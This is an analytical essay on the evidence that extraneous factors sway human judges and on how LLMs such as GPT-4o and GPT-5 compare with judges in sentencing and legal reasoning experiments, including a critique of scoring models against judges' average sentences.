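People lose an hour of the night when the clocks go forward in spring. *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (Cho, Barnes and Guanara, 2017) compared the sentences that American federal judges gave on the following Monday with those they gave on the Mondays immediately before and after it. From 1992 to 2003, sentences were about 5% longer on the Monday after the clock change. The researchers calculated that a difference that large would arise by chance only 0.5% of the time.

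Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that the result came from a different statistical model than the one the article described. The described model, which he considers better, gave no significant effect. Even the model that produced the result gave a much smaller and nonsignificant effect once he accounted for whether judges imposed any prison time.

The last point matters because the average prison sentence can rise without any sentence getting longer. Suppose a judge would normally give five offenders two months each and five others 40 months, an average of 21. If she feels lenient one Monday and sends the first five home, the average among those she still sends to prison is 40 months. Spamann reported in his 2017 draft of the comment that judges were more lenient on sleepy Mondays by a second measure of harshness.

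"Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers" reported that US judges gave longer sentences on "sleepy Mondays," the Mondays right after daylight saving time begins. Holger Spamann checked the years 2004 to 2016 and found no sign of the effect. In a draft of his comment on the paper, he noted that sentences in those years were on average shorter on sleepy Mondays. This is the most damaging objection because it doesn't depend on which model is best for the original data.

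### How an effect can appear from nothing

Studies that search court records for extraneous factors share some weaknesses, including the number of factors a researcher could try. Roodman notes that Heyes and his co-authors had earlier studied stock prices and baseball umpires using three measures of air pollution and six of the weather. Fine particles seemed to affect the stock market, while fine particles and carbon monoxide seemed to affect the umpires. In their study of asylum judges, the main factor reported was temperature.

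Suppose that none of nine factors has any effect and that each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one factor looks significant is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

This doesn't mean that Heyes and Saberian tried nine factors and reported the one that worked, but a reader who sees only the published paper can't tell how many factors a researcher tried. Placebo tests don't help much. If chance alone linked rulings to the same day's temperature, there is no reason to expect a link to the temperature 100 days later, so the false effect would pass the test.

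A researcher can also analyse one factor in many ways, because she has to decide which cases to leave out, what to hold fixed and how to calculate the uncertainty. Leaving out Chinese applicants was one such choice, and so was the model in the sleep study. These choices can change the result. Spamann's own 1990–2019 estimate is statistically significant if one treats the months in a city as independent and not quite significant if one doesn't. A researcher who expected heat to make judges more lenient could have published the significant result.

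Journals prefer to publish significant results, and an estimate usually has to be about 1.96 times its standard error to count as significant. In Heyes and Saberian's corrected analysis, the standard error was 0.48, so an estimate had to exceed 0.94 points to be significant, and theirs was 0.97. If the true effect of heat were 0.2 points, an estimate from a study of that size would have to be nearly five times the true effect to reach significance. This is one reason why, as Chatziathanasiou says, psychological effects tend to be larger when researchers first report them than in later replications.

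Finally, a study can include many cases but few of the events it is testing. The sleep study had many sentences but only twelve Mondays after the clocks went forward, one for each year. Anything else that happened on a few of those Mondays, such as a long sentence in a big fraud case, could have affected the result.

People still cite these findings despite the objections. Meier and colleagues' 2025 paper on Israeli parole cites both the sleep study and the heat study as evidence that judges rule more harshly when they are tired or in a bad mood. The paper's own estimates don't depend on either study, but a reader could easily think that several independent studies support the same conclusion.

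### Football, runs of rulings and fasting

Meier and colleagues also cite *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018), the source of the claim about football. The paper compares juvenile court sentences in Louisiana with the results of the state's leading college team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win. Unexpected wins made no difference, nor did losses in games expected to be close. The effect was larger for judges who had studied at the team's university, as one would expect if disappointment was the cause.

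Still, a college team plays about a dozen games in a regular season and loses few of those it should win, so the finding depends on a small number of unexpected losses. The pattern is also complicated, since only those losses matter and, as Eren and Mocan report, the extra punishment fell mainly on black defendants. I consider the finding suggestive, and a test on another state's judges and team would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

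*Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examines whether people making a series of decisions act on the belief that after a run of one result the other is due. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted it to the previous applicant. Loan officers and baseball umpires also tended to alternate. The umpires' calls can be checked for errors because cameras record where each pitch went.

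The Israeli parole judges instead tended to repeat their previous ruling, possibly because strong cases arrived in runs. Such runs can't explain the asylum judges' tendency to alternate and would, if anything, hide it. This makes the asylum result harder to dismiss as a confound, though the effect is small, at about three percentage points.

*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) used roughly half a million cases and found that when the daily fast was longer, Muslim judges acquitted more defendants and higher courts reversed their decisions less often. This goes against the popular idea that hunger makes judges harsh. Muslims who observe Ramadan don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset for a month. The length of the daily fast varies with the latitude of the court, and it varies with the year because the Islamic calendar moves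 through the seasons.

Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity, and a longer fast may make a judge think more about mercy, so the finding does not isolate the effect of hunger. Still, the claim that an empty stomach makes judges refuse parole does not explain why judges who had gone without food all day were more lenient.

### Dice and prison sentences

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) avoided the problems of court records by running experiments. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, they gave German legal professionals a written description of a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. Each participant rolled the dice, said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then proposed a sentence. Those who rolled 3 proposed about five months on average, compared with about eight for those who rolled 9.

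Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one considers. Everybody read the same case and only the dice differed, so the cause is clear. Anchoring is also one of the more reliable findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated four anchoring experiments with more than 6,000 people, who estimated quantities such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and found strong effects in all four.

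However, neither those people nor the German professionals were actually sentencing anyone. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, observes that research on bias in law relies mainly on written cases like this one, which may not reflect decisions at work. A judge in court hears arguments from both sides and has to give a real person a sentence that another court may review. Prosecutors do ask for a particular number of months, so anchoring probably has some influence on real sentences, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

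### Which designs deserve more trust

These studies differ in how well they separate the factor of interest from everything else. The table puts the weakest design first.

| Design | How it deals with confounds | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of rulings | It leaves them in place | Parole rates early and late in a session | The cases may differ |
| Comparison with statistical controls | It holds recorded differences fixed | Parole rates among prisoners with similar records | Unrecorded differences remain |
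| Variation that nobody planned | Cases should be alike on average | Heat, clock changes, football results | There may be few events and many ways to analyse them |
| Random assignment by the court | A lottery spreads the cases evenly | Differences between judges | The lottery shows that judges differ, but not why |
| Controlled experiment | The researcher changes one thing only | Loaded dice | People may behave differently in a real case |

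The ranking concerns only whether the factor caused the difference. An experiment with 50 people and an invented shoplifter may be a worse guide to the size of an effect in real courts than half a million rulings. A good design also doesn't protect against bad data or selective reporting, as the heat study showed. Researchers can best prevent selective reporting by publishing their plan before they see the data. Roodman knew of no such plan from either side in the dispute about heat.

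### Differences between judges

Many American courts assign cases to judges at random, so large differences between the rulings of judges in the same court must come from the judges themselves. Under the rules, being assigned a particular judge is no reason for a longer sentence, so the judge's identity is an extraneous factor.

Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that in 1986–87 two typical federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in their average prison sentence. Congress had already ordered sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range based mainly on the crime and the offender's record, and the gap narrowed to about 11% in the first years after they took effect. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory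 Guidelines Regime?*, found that the differences between judges then grew again. The gap changed with how much freedom judges had, which is further evidence that it is real.

Differences between judges are much larger in asylum cases. Spamann reports that a judge at the 75th percentile of generosity grants asylum over 20 percentage points more often than one at the 25th, even after adjusting for the applicant's nationality and other recorded factors. If Heyes and Saberian's original estimate had been right, the temperature would have had to change by almost 190°F to have as large an effect.

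Averages can also hide disagreement. If two judges grant asylum to shares *p* and *q* of the same applicants, they must disagree on at least |*p* − *q*| of them, but two judges who each grant half could disagree about every applicant. Roodman cites Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, who found one judge who never granted asylum to Chinese applicants and another who granted it to 90% of them. If their caseloads were similar, the two judges would have disagreed on at least nine applicants in ten.

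Politics explains some of the variation in sentences. *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2017) compares judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents, using the random assignment of over 500,000 federal defendants. The gap in sentences between black defendants and similar non-black defendants was wider under the Republican appointees.

Judges' politics are more strongly linked to their votes on the U.S. Supreme Court than in lower courts. In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, Segal and Cover (1989) scored how liberal or conservative each nominee looked in newspaper editorials before confirmation. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the justices' later votes on civil liberties, where 1 would be a perfect match. The editorials came before the votes, so the votes can't have influenced the scores. The justices also hear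 the same cases at the same time, which removes the main confound in the parole data. But the Supreme Court chooses hard cases on which lower courts often disagree, so politics probably matters much less in routine cases.

### What is safe to assume about human judges

Anyone comparing AI with human judges can assume that the result of a case often depends on which judge hears it. Differences between judges are largest where they have the most discretion. It is also reasonable to assume that politics influences contested cases in high courts and that judges' sentences shift towards numbers they have been shown.

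The evidence doesn't justify assuming that judges become much harsher when they are hungry, hot or short of sleep. The best data on the order of parole cases suggest an effect of about ten percentage points, though the true effect might be zero. For heat, Spamann's federal sentencing data are consistent with a change of at most about a third of a percentage point in the chance of prison for every 10°F. These are averages, though, and Berthet warns that research on bias tends to neglect differences between individuals. A few judges might be badly affected by a poor night's sleep even if most are not.

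The differences between judges are therefore a much better argument for considering AI in courts than the hungry judge effect is. They are evidence of noise, which implies error if every case has a single right answer, since two judges who disagree can't both be right. Two judges who disagree on nine cases in ten must then be wrong in at least 45% of their rulings on average. This doesn't establish which judge is wrong more often, and it doesn't hold if the law allows more than one acceptable answer.

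## When a human departure from the rule is an error and when it is judgment

When the law allows more than one acceptable answer, a judge who departs from the expected ruling may be using her judgment rather than making a mistake. Telling the two apart, or calling a factor extraneous, requires a view of what the decision is for. Suppose Tomas cries at his parole hearing and the judge feels sorry for him. If parole exists only to release prisoners who are unlikely to commit another crime, her pity is extraneous. If parole also exists to show mercy to people whom prison has already changed, her pity may be a response to a good reason for release.

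American law has treated appeals to emotion differently depending on who is deciding and what the question is. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people in front of them, but it also cites a court that wrote in 1897 that tears had always been a legitimate argument before a jury. Remorse is often a reason for a shorter sentence, but not for thinking that a trial court misread a statute.

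### What formalists and realists disagree about

The hungry judge study tested a caricature of realism. The serious dispute between formalists and realists is about how far rules settle cases. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) summarises the formalist position as holding that the law is determinate enough for judges to decide by deduction. Realists answer that the rules often permit several conclusions, and that judges then choose one based on their sense of fairness, politics or temperament.

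The words "formalist" and "realist" can apply to how judges decide or to how they should decide. *The Judge Variable* (2025) quotes Montesquieu's description of a judge as the "mouthpiece of the law", and adds that his supporters think a judge should be nothing more. Somebody can therefore be a realist about what judges do and a formalist about what they ought to do. Such a person thinks that sympathy often sways judges and that this is a fault. Experiments can test how judges decide, but a claim about how they should decide needs a further argument.

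*The Judge Variable* describes an experiment that would settle the debate by controlling everything except the judge, but says that recruiting judges for it has proved impractical. Two researchers had already run a similar experiment on a small scale.

### One appeal for judges, students and GPT-4o

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 32 U.S. federal judges (31 in later papers) spend 55 minutes on an appeal. They used a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court that tried war crimes. They changed some details and wrote fictitious briefs that focused on one easily understood legal issue.

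The researchers varied whether the trial court's judgment agreed with a precedent, an earlier decision on the same issue. They also varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. Each judge saw one of the four combinations. The researchers also surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to matter more than the portrait.

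The professors were wrong. The rates at which judges upheld the judgment differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet in their written reasons the judges discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character.

Both results are rough because only about 16 judges considered each defendant. With groups that small, a gap of 45 points has a standard error of up to 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. A 20-point effect of the precedent would usually have gone undetected. The precedent was also weak, so a judge could reasonably give it little weight.

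In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and a larger team later tested 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and India, on a similar appeal. They varied the precedent, how sympathetic the defendant was, and a number that might anchor the sentence, like the roll of the loaded dice in the shoplifting experiment. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. They estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the legally irrelevant factors, and could rule out that it was much larger. So the finding that precedent hardly mattered has much better support than the 45-point figure for sympathy.

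Spamann and Klöhn also gave the original case to 91 students at elite American law schools. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), they report "diametrically opposed results". The precedent was strongly associated with the students' decisions, and the defendant's portrait was not. The students also differed from the judges in how they consulted the documents and in the reasons they wrote, which suggests that they reached their verdicts by a different process.

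In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and it behaved like the students.

| Who decided | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges (31 or 32) | None detected | A gap of 45 points between the two defendants |
| Law students (91) | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. The model would acknowledge that the defendant was sympathetic and then dismiss this as legally irrelevant.

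Posner has since suggested a reason for this. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports on a lecture he gave. He thinks AI systems learn the "official story" of the law, meaning the reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind it. The 2016 results fit this explanation well. If judges respond to a defendant's character but never write about it, a model that learns from their opinions will learn that precedent decides cases and character doesn't. The students had also trained by reading opinions. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and OpenAI's later training of the model to be fair or cautious could have had the same effect.

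### A car accident and a cap on damages

In another experiment, federal judges showed no sign of being swayed by sympathy. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 of them 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data.

The case depended on *choice of law*, which is how a court picks the law to apply when an accident involves more than one state. Klerman and Spamann told each judge that the court was in Wyoming or in South Dakota, and they varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and which party was more sympathetic. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

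Suppose two people from Nebraska collide in Kansas. A court in Wyoming should apply Kansas law. A court in South Dakota would probably choose Nebraska law, because both people live there. The choice affects how much money the injured person gets, since one of the two states limits damages.

The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. Klerman and Spamann reported in a 2021 version of the paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. In a summary for a law blog, they wrote that judges favoured the plaintiff somewhat under both the rule and the standard. Judges in South Dakota also tended to decide by the place of the accident, which was the usual American rule before the 1960s but is not South Dakota's test.

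In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, but some other LLMs made mistakes. Commentators summarised the results as 100% for GPT-5 and 52% for the judges.

The judges' score of 52% is about what random guessing would produce, but very different habits would also produce it. Suppose the researchers spread the judges evenly over the versions of the case. A judge who always awarded full compensation would be right about half the time, because the law required the cap in about half the versions. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also be right about half the time, in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the judges were careless, generous to injured people or loyal to an older rule.

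GPT-5's perfect score comes from several versions of a single problem, so it is evidence that the model can solve that problem but not that it rarely errs in law. Klerman and Spamann's paper had also been public since 2021, so the problem and its solution may have been in GPT-5's training data.

### Whether LLMs are formalists

GPT-4o pays attention to more than the letter of a rule, although Posner and Saran call it a formalist. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested how people and LLMs apply everyday rules when the wording and the purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets disturbing its customers. A visitor who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a visitor who brings an unruly monkey does the reverse. Participants rated how far they agreed that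 each visitor had broken the rule.

In the first experiment, Nunes and colleagues compared 115 people with GPT-4o and three other models. Wording and purpose both affected the ratings of the people and of every model. To check that the models had not memorised earlier studies, the researchers also wrote new cases after the models' training had ended. People relied slightly less on the wording in the new cases than in the old ones, and all four models shifted the same way. The researchers did not expect this shift, and memorisation does not easily explain it.

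GPT-4o's answers therefore depend on a rule's purpose, at least in a restaurant, but not on sympathy for the defendant in an appeal about war crimes. These results are compatible, and a careful formalist might reach both. The purpose of a ban on dogs helps determine what the ban means, but a defendant's character doesn't help interpret a law on war crimes.

Newer models are also easier to steer than GPT-4o was. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) used the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 as the judge and told it to adopt traits such as being formalist, highly empathetic or impatient. The instructions changed the substance of its rulings as well as their style. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), LLMs played jurors with different backgrounds and beliefs in controversial criminal cases. Emotional statements by the defendant sometimes worked in the defendant's favour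 and sometimes against, and the verdicts depended partly on the jurors' ideology and their affinity with the defendant.

The simulated jurors had instructions to play particular people, so they don't show how an LLM would decide if asked to be a judge. But together with the court simulation, they make it unlikely that indifference to sympathy is a fixed property of LLMs. Purushothama, Min and colleagues also found that LLMs are unstable in reading legal texts (*Not ready for the bench*, 2025). If a sentence of instructions can make an LLM a strict judge or an empathetic one, someone has to decide which is better.

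### The case that the judges erred

The simplest reading of both experiments is that the judges got the law wrong. This also happens outside the laboratory. *Judicial Mistakes in Discovery* (2018) mentions research on arbitration, class actions and other areas in which federal judges failed to apply the law, "either consciously or by mistake". In the accident case, judges had 50 minutes to answer an unfamiliar question that they would normally research for longer and discuss with their clerks. Applying South Dakota's old rule instead of its current one looks like a mistake made in a hurry.

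In the war crimes appeal, the strongest evidence of error is that the judges never cited the defendant's character as a reason for their rulings. They could have done so if they thought it was a good reason. They gave other reasons instead, which suggests that they either didn't notice its influence or didn't think they could defend it.

Judges who dislike the result of a rule can object openly. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), an exchange between the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton and the law professor Nancy Rapoport, Norton says that if the law and the evidence compel a bad precedent she will "hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote to explain why she dislikes the result and urge the higher court to reconsider. She also notes that bankruptcy judges have some limited power to "do equity", that is, to adjust a result for fairness. A judge who uses that power is following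 the law, because the law gives it to her.

### The case that they used their judgment

Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or practical results. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who always enforced the wording of a rule against dogs would turn away a guide dog. *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (2017) similarly describes trial judges' willingness to question precedents that could lead to poor results as central to judging in common-law systems, where much of the law develops through court decisions.

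On this reading, the word "error" is misleading. Posner and Saran concede in *Silicon Formalism* that they use it for any departure from the law, and that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows. They leave open whether LLMs that always follow the law are becoming better or worse judges than people.

They also argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than federal judges because it decided the appeal much as the law students did, and students are presumably worse judges. Posner made this point in 2026 by asking his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

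This argument is weak. Students would be worse judges for many reasons, such as their inexperience with witnesses, lawyers and trials, but none of these shows that they were worse at deciding this appeal. Learner drivers check their mirrors more often than experienced drivers, but that doesn't make checking mirrors a mistake. Experience can teach judges when a rule will do harm, but it can also teach them that nobody will stop them from following their feelings. We can't tell which lesson the federal judges had learned without already knowing whether sympathy was a good reason to rule as they did.

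The argument from bad results is better, but it fits some departures more easily than others. Letting in the guide dog serves the purpose of the ban, and the same reason applies to every guide dog. Refusing to cap an injured person's damages is harder to defend this way, since the purpose of a cap is to limit what injured people receive. A judge who ignores the cap out of concern for the injured is rejecting the legislature's choice. Wyoming's rule about the place of the accident gives her no discretion to do so, while South Dakota's standard gives her some. If discretion explained the departures, judges should have departed much more often under the standard than under the rule. They departed somewhat more often, but Posner and Saran report that the difference was not statistically significant.

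The sympathetic defendant is the hardest case to explain as discretion, because his appeal raised an issue of law and his character was irrelevant to it. Defending the judges on the ground that an appeal is the last chance to correct an unjust punishment changes the purpose of the decision from checking the trial court's reading of the law to deciding what the defendant deserves.

### Unequal sympathy

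Even if mercy is a proper part of judging, a judge who shows it to defendants she feels for will tend to help the ones who are easiest for her to feel for. Imagine 100 defendants who are equally sorry for what they did. Half of them have fluent lawyers and a manner the judge finds familiar. She recognises the remorse of 80% of this group and 40% of the others, and shows mercy to those whose remorse she recognises, which is 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. All 60 deserved it, but people in the second group were half as likely to receive it, for reasons unrelated to what they did or how they felt.

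The example is invented, but the racial gap in sentences that Cohen and Yang studied suggests that real judges also use their discretion unevenly. If sympathy is one of the causes, an AI system that copied the judges' mercy would also copy its uneven distribution. The simulated jurors whose verdicts depended on affinity show that a model can reproduce this kind of partiality.

Defenders of discretion can reply that abolishing it would make the two groups equal by taking mercy away from 60 people who deserved it. This is a fair objection to making judges ignore remorse, but a weaker one to a law that names remorse as a reason and requires judges to look for it in every case. The 20% of one group and the 60% of the other whose remorse the judge missed would then have grounds to appeal, and a higher court could check whether she treated the two groups alike. However, a list of reasons will omit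 some that matter, which is why people wanted discretion in the first place.

The objection is also weaker when the departures don't depend on who the individuals are. In the accident case, judges favoured injured people in general, not whichever party they found more sympathetic. That policy may be wrong, but it doesn't give plaintiffs the judge likes an advantage over other plaintiffs.

Posner and Saran seem to think the benefits of discretion usually outweigh this cost. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, suggests using GPT-4 where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud judgment. They added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases. They offer no evidence for this doubt. Parole decisions, which can involve hundreds of similar files a month, would be an obvious place to look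 for it.

### Why the rulings alone can't settle it

Without further assumptions, a researcher can't tell errors from judgment by collecting more data, because even thousands of rulings would not show what judges value and where they slip. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by observing what they do, but the proof applies to judges as well.

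They describe a person with two components. One is a *reward function*, *R*, which gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person values. The other is a *planner*, *p*, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The result is the person's *policy*, π, a complete list of what she does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and wants to recover *p* and *R*, which is like trying to work out two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten.

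Take a judge who hears two appeals that are identical in law, one from a remorseful defendant and one from a defiant one. The law requires her to uphold both convictions. She overturns the remorseful man's conviction and upholds the defiant man's. All the following accounts of her fit:

| What she values | How she turns it into rulings | Which ruling is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the law | Pity sometimes gets the better of her | The remorseful man's |
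| Applying the law, with mercy for the remorseful | Without error | Neither |
| Mercy for everybody | Anger at defiance gets the better of her | The defiant man's |
| Punishing remorse and rewarding defiance | She always does the opposite of what she values | Both |
| Nothing | She rules this way out of habit | Neither, since no ruling is better than another |

Hearing more cases doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the person's whole policy π and so can predict every action. Even then, any reward function *R* is compatible with the policy, because there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. The last row of the table describes a judge with such a planner.

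The account on which she does the opposite of what she values follows a similar trick. Let −*R* be the reward function that scores everything the other way round, and let −*p* be a planner that first reverses the values it receives and then acts as *p* would. Two reversals cancel out, so

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Every sensible account of a judge therefore has a twin on which she wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

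Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these accounts, absurd as they seem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Once there is a program for the judge's policy, adding "and she values nothing" or "and she values exactly what she does" takes only a few more lines. Reversing the values in the sensible account takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed account is about as simple.

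The sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to specify every bias the judge has and how strong each one is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, which seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a "sensible" account and the result also depends on using a reasonable programming language.

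An AI system that acted on the wrong account of why a human departed from the rule could perform badly. A policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with everything it has observed would give it at least half of the largest regret possible.

People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree, which seems to contradict the result. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observed behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's claim that one can't conclude what ought to be from what is without an additional premise.

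Asking the judge may not settle whether her departure was an error or judgment, because her answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote reasons, but those reasons fit a judge who didn't notice her sympathy as well as one who noticed it and thought it wiser not to mention it. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People's accounts of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

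Anybody who uses judges' records to find their mistakes needs an assumption from outside the records. It is easy to agree, for example, that the time of day is no reason to refuse parole. The law supplies other assumptions, such as the oath to put feelings aside, under which the 45-point gap would be an error. But someone who believes experienced judges have learned when to break the rules will treat the gap as evidence of what they have learned.

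Both sides may accept a more modest assumption, that a departure counts as judgment only if the judge would state her reason openly and apply it to everyone in the same position. Norton's use of her power to do equity could pass this test, and so could letting in the guide dog. The rulings in the war crimes appeal fail it as they stand, because no judge named the defendant's character as a reason. A realist could object that the test is unfair to judges, since a higher court would probably overturn a ruling that openly gave sympathy as its reason.

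## Agreement with human decisions as a measure of correctness

The pooled-human standard seems to avoid the dispute about when judges may depart from a rule. A researcher who treats the judges' average answer as correct can score an AI system against it without deciding whether any one ruling was a mistake. But a good score is meaningful only to the extent that the judges' errors cancel out.

### A benchmark of 123 retired judges

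The University of Haifa study *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, which the journal *Justice Quarterly* accepted for publication in 2026, relies heavily on this standard. Retired judges sentenced two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude, using three types of prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, a few-shot prompt adds worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

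Every LLM was more consistent than the judges and deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The researchers conclude that "when properly prompted, LLMs can deliver more accurate sentencing decisions than human judges".

Judging whether a sentence is accurate requires some idea of the correct sentence, which the researchers acknowledge is unknown. They defend the judges' average as a "conservative benchmark", arguing that it is a minimal standard and that a model that does better than the judges even by this standard must be closer to any plausible right answer.

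### What averaging removes

Simple algebra is enough to test this defence. Let *t* be the right sentence for a case, *s* the sentence that one judge gives, and *m* the mean of all the judges' sentences. Then

average of (*s* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*s* − *m*)²

The average squared error of a group of judgments equals the squared distance between the group's mean and the right answer, plus the variance within the group. The first term comes from shared bias and the second from noise, so averaging many judges' sentences removes only the noise.

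Suppose five judges give 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months for the same robbery. Their mean is 24 months, and their average distance from it is 7.2 months. A model that gives 20 months is 4 months from the mean, so by the Haifa measure it is more accurate than the judges.

Now suppose the right sentence is 36 months, because most of the judges underestimated how badly the robbery had injured the victim. The model is off by 16 months, and the judges are off by 12 on average. The one judge who got the sentence right is one of the two farthest from the mean. The judges' mean squared error is (24 − 36)² + 72 = 216, and the model's squared error is (20 − 36)² = 256.

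The result depends on where the right sentence lies:

| Right sentence (months) | Average judge's distance from it | Model's distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 24 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 36 | 12 | 16 |

The model is more accurate than the average judge if the right sentence is below 28 months and less accurate if it is above. Two of the five judges chose a sentence above 28 months, so the right sentence could plausibly be above 28 too. A model can therefore be closer than the average judge to the judges' mean sentence but further from a plausible right answer.

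### How far the defence holds

The Haifa researchers are still partly right. A model that gave exactly 24 months would never do worse than the average judge, whatever the right sentence was, because it would have the same bias and no noise. A model that gives a sentence near the mean keeps most of this advantage.

How near it has to be depends on the spread of the judges' sentences. Let *V* be the variance of those sentences, *d* the model's distance from their mean, and *b* the distance from the mean to the right sentence. The worst case for the model is that it errs on one side of the mean and the right sentence lies on the other, so that its error is *d* + *b*. Its squared error is then lower than the judges' if (*d* + *b*)² < *b*² + *V*, which simplifies to

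*b* < (*V* − *d*²) / 2*d*

In the example, *V* is 72 and *d* is 4, so the model has the lower squared error as long as the right sentence is less than 7 months above the mean. The limit was 4 months with plain distance, because squaring gives more weight to the judges' largest misses. The shared bias needed to reverse the result grows as the judges disagree more and as the model gets closer to their mean.

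So if the judges' shared bias was small, the Haifa result is a good reason to prefer the LLMs to a randomly chosen judge on those two cases. But we can't tell from the judges' sentences how large that bias was, since the same five numbers are compatible with a correct sentence of 24 months or 36.

The achievement is also more modest than it sounds, because anyone who gives middling sentences will be close to the mean, including a clerk who looks up the usual sentence for each crime. A court could get a similar benefit by averaging the sentences of a panel of judges. With three judges drawn at random from a large pool with the same spread as the five above, the noise would fall from 72 to 24. If the right sentence is 36 months, the panel's expected squared error would be 144 + 24 = 168, compared with 216 for one judge and 256 for the model.

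Two cases are also too few to test whether a model can tell serious crimes from less serious ones. A model might give sentences near the mean for one rape and one assault and still rank a hundred assaults badly by seriousness.

### When the model shares the judges' bias

Comparison with the judges' mean is least informative when the model and the judges err in the same direction, a realistic worry because LLMs learn from human-written text. Sun, Zappala and colleagues, in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, repeated a mock jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in place of the jurors. The original experiment found that factors including the defendant's race and social status influenced human jurors. Sun and colleagues report that the models may be more consistent than people but share some of their biases.

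These models are about two years old, but newer ones aren't necessarily fairer. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested the judicial fairness of many LLMs and found that neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect. If a model and the judges both treat poor defendants more harshly, measuring accuracy by their agreement will count this shared bias as correct.

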